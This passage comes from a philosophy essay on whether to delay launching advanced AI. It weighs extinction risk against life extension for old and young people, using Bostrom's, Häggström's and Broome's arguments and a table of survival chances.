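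Whether a grandmother who cares equally about herself and her grandchild should want to delay AI depends on how many years it would add to their lives. Suppose she has a life expectancy of ten more years and her grandchild is certain to live for another seventy. Launching AI now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, which would fall to about 7 per cent in ten years. If success adds 20 years to each life, waiting ten years reduces the grandmother's expected remaining life by about 7 years and increases the grandchild's by about 12, so she should want to wait. But if success adds 1,400 years to each life, waiting reduces hers by more than 600 years and increases the grandchild's by fewer than 200, so she should want to launch now.

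Many grandparents would not weigh their own years equally with a grandchild's, though. They would give up much of their own future to protect a grandchild, and would be horrified if the grandchild took a serious risk of death for them. If this attitude is common, concern for family favours waiting.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects more generally that Bostrom considers only people now alive, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. That is only a guess, and a dying patient might well answer differently from a healthy student. Bostrom replies to similar complaints that he endorses this way of judging only as one part of a more plausible view.

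Häggström also complains that the paper says nothing about consent. In his answer to Kulveit, Bostrom says that we can analyse an operation to inform a patient's choice without making the choice for her. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it weakens the analogy, because a heart patient who accepts surgery risks only her own life, while an old person who accepts the risk from AI accepts it for every child as well. A vote would not fully solve the problem, because children have the most years to lose and can't vote.

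Bostrom, by contrast, worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and that by then a new group in charge will have its own reasons for delay.

### Unequal claims and a single risk

On Broome's theory, equal chances are fair when claims are equal. We might say that everyone has an equally strong claim not to be killed, whatever their age, just as the law treats murdering an old person as the same crime as murdering a child. An extinction risk that gives everyone the same chance of death would then be fair. But if the strength of a claim is proportional to the years its holder stands to lose, a child with seventy years left has a claim seven times as strong as that of someone with ten, and giving them the same chance of death is unfair to the child.

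A weighted lottery for a kidney could give the child a better chance, but nobody can give children a better chance than their grandparents of surviving extinction. We can lower the risk for everybody, or we can change when we face it, and the timing affects people differently. The next table compares a healthy 20-year-old with someone who has ten years left, assuming a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

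| Launch | AI kills the 20-year-old | She lives to benefit | AI kills the old person | He lives to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| In 5 years | 12% | 88% | 7% | 53% |
| In 10 years | 7% | 92% | 3% | 34% |

Launching now gives both of them the same chance of every outcome. Anyone who thinks equal chances are enough for fairness should count this in favour of launching immediately, although it also gives both of them the highest chance of being killed by AI.

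Waiting better satisfies both people's claims not to be killed, but the old man loses a chance to benefit by being saved from old age. Their claims not to be killed therefore conflict with his claim to be saved. If the two kinds of claim are equally strong, he has a strong case for moving quickly. But if developers have a stronger duty not to kill people than to cure them, the 20-year-old's claim is stronger, both because she has more years to lose and because someone would be taking them from her.

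This doesn't justify waiting for ever. After twenty years, the risk would have fallen to about 2 per cent, and another year would reduce it by only a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who then had ten years left to live would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of dying during that year. At some point it becomes unreasonable to ask him to wait for such a small improvement in other people's safety.
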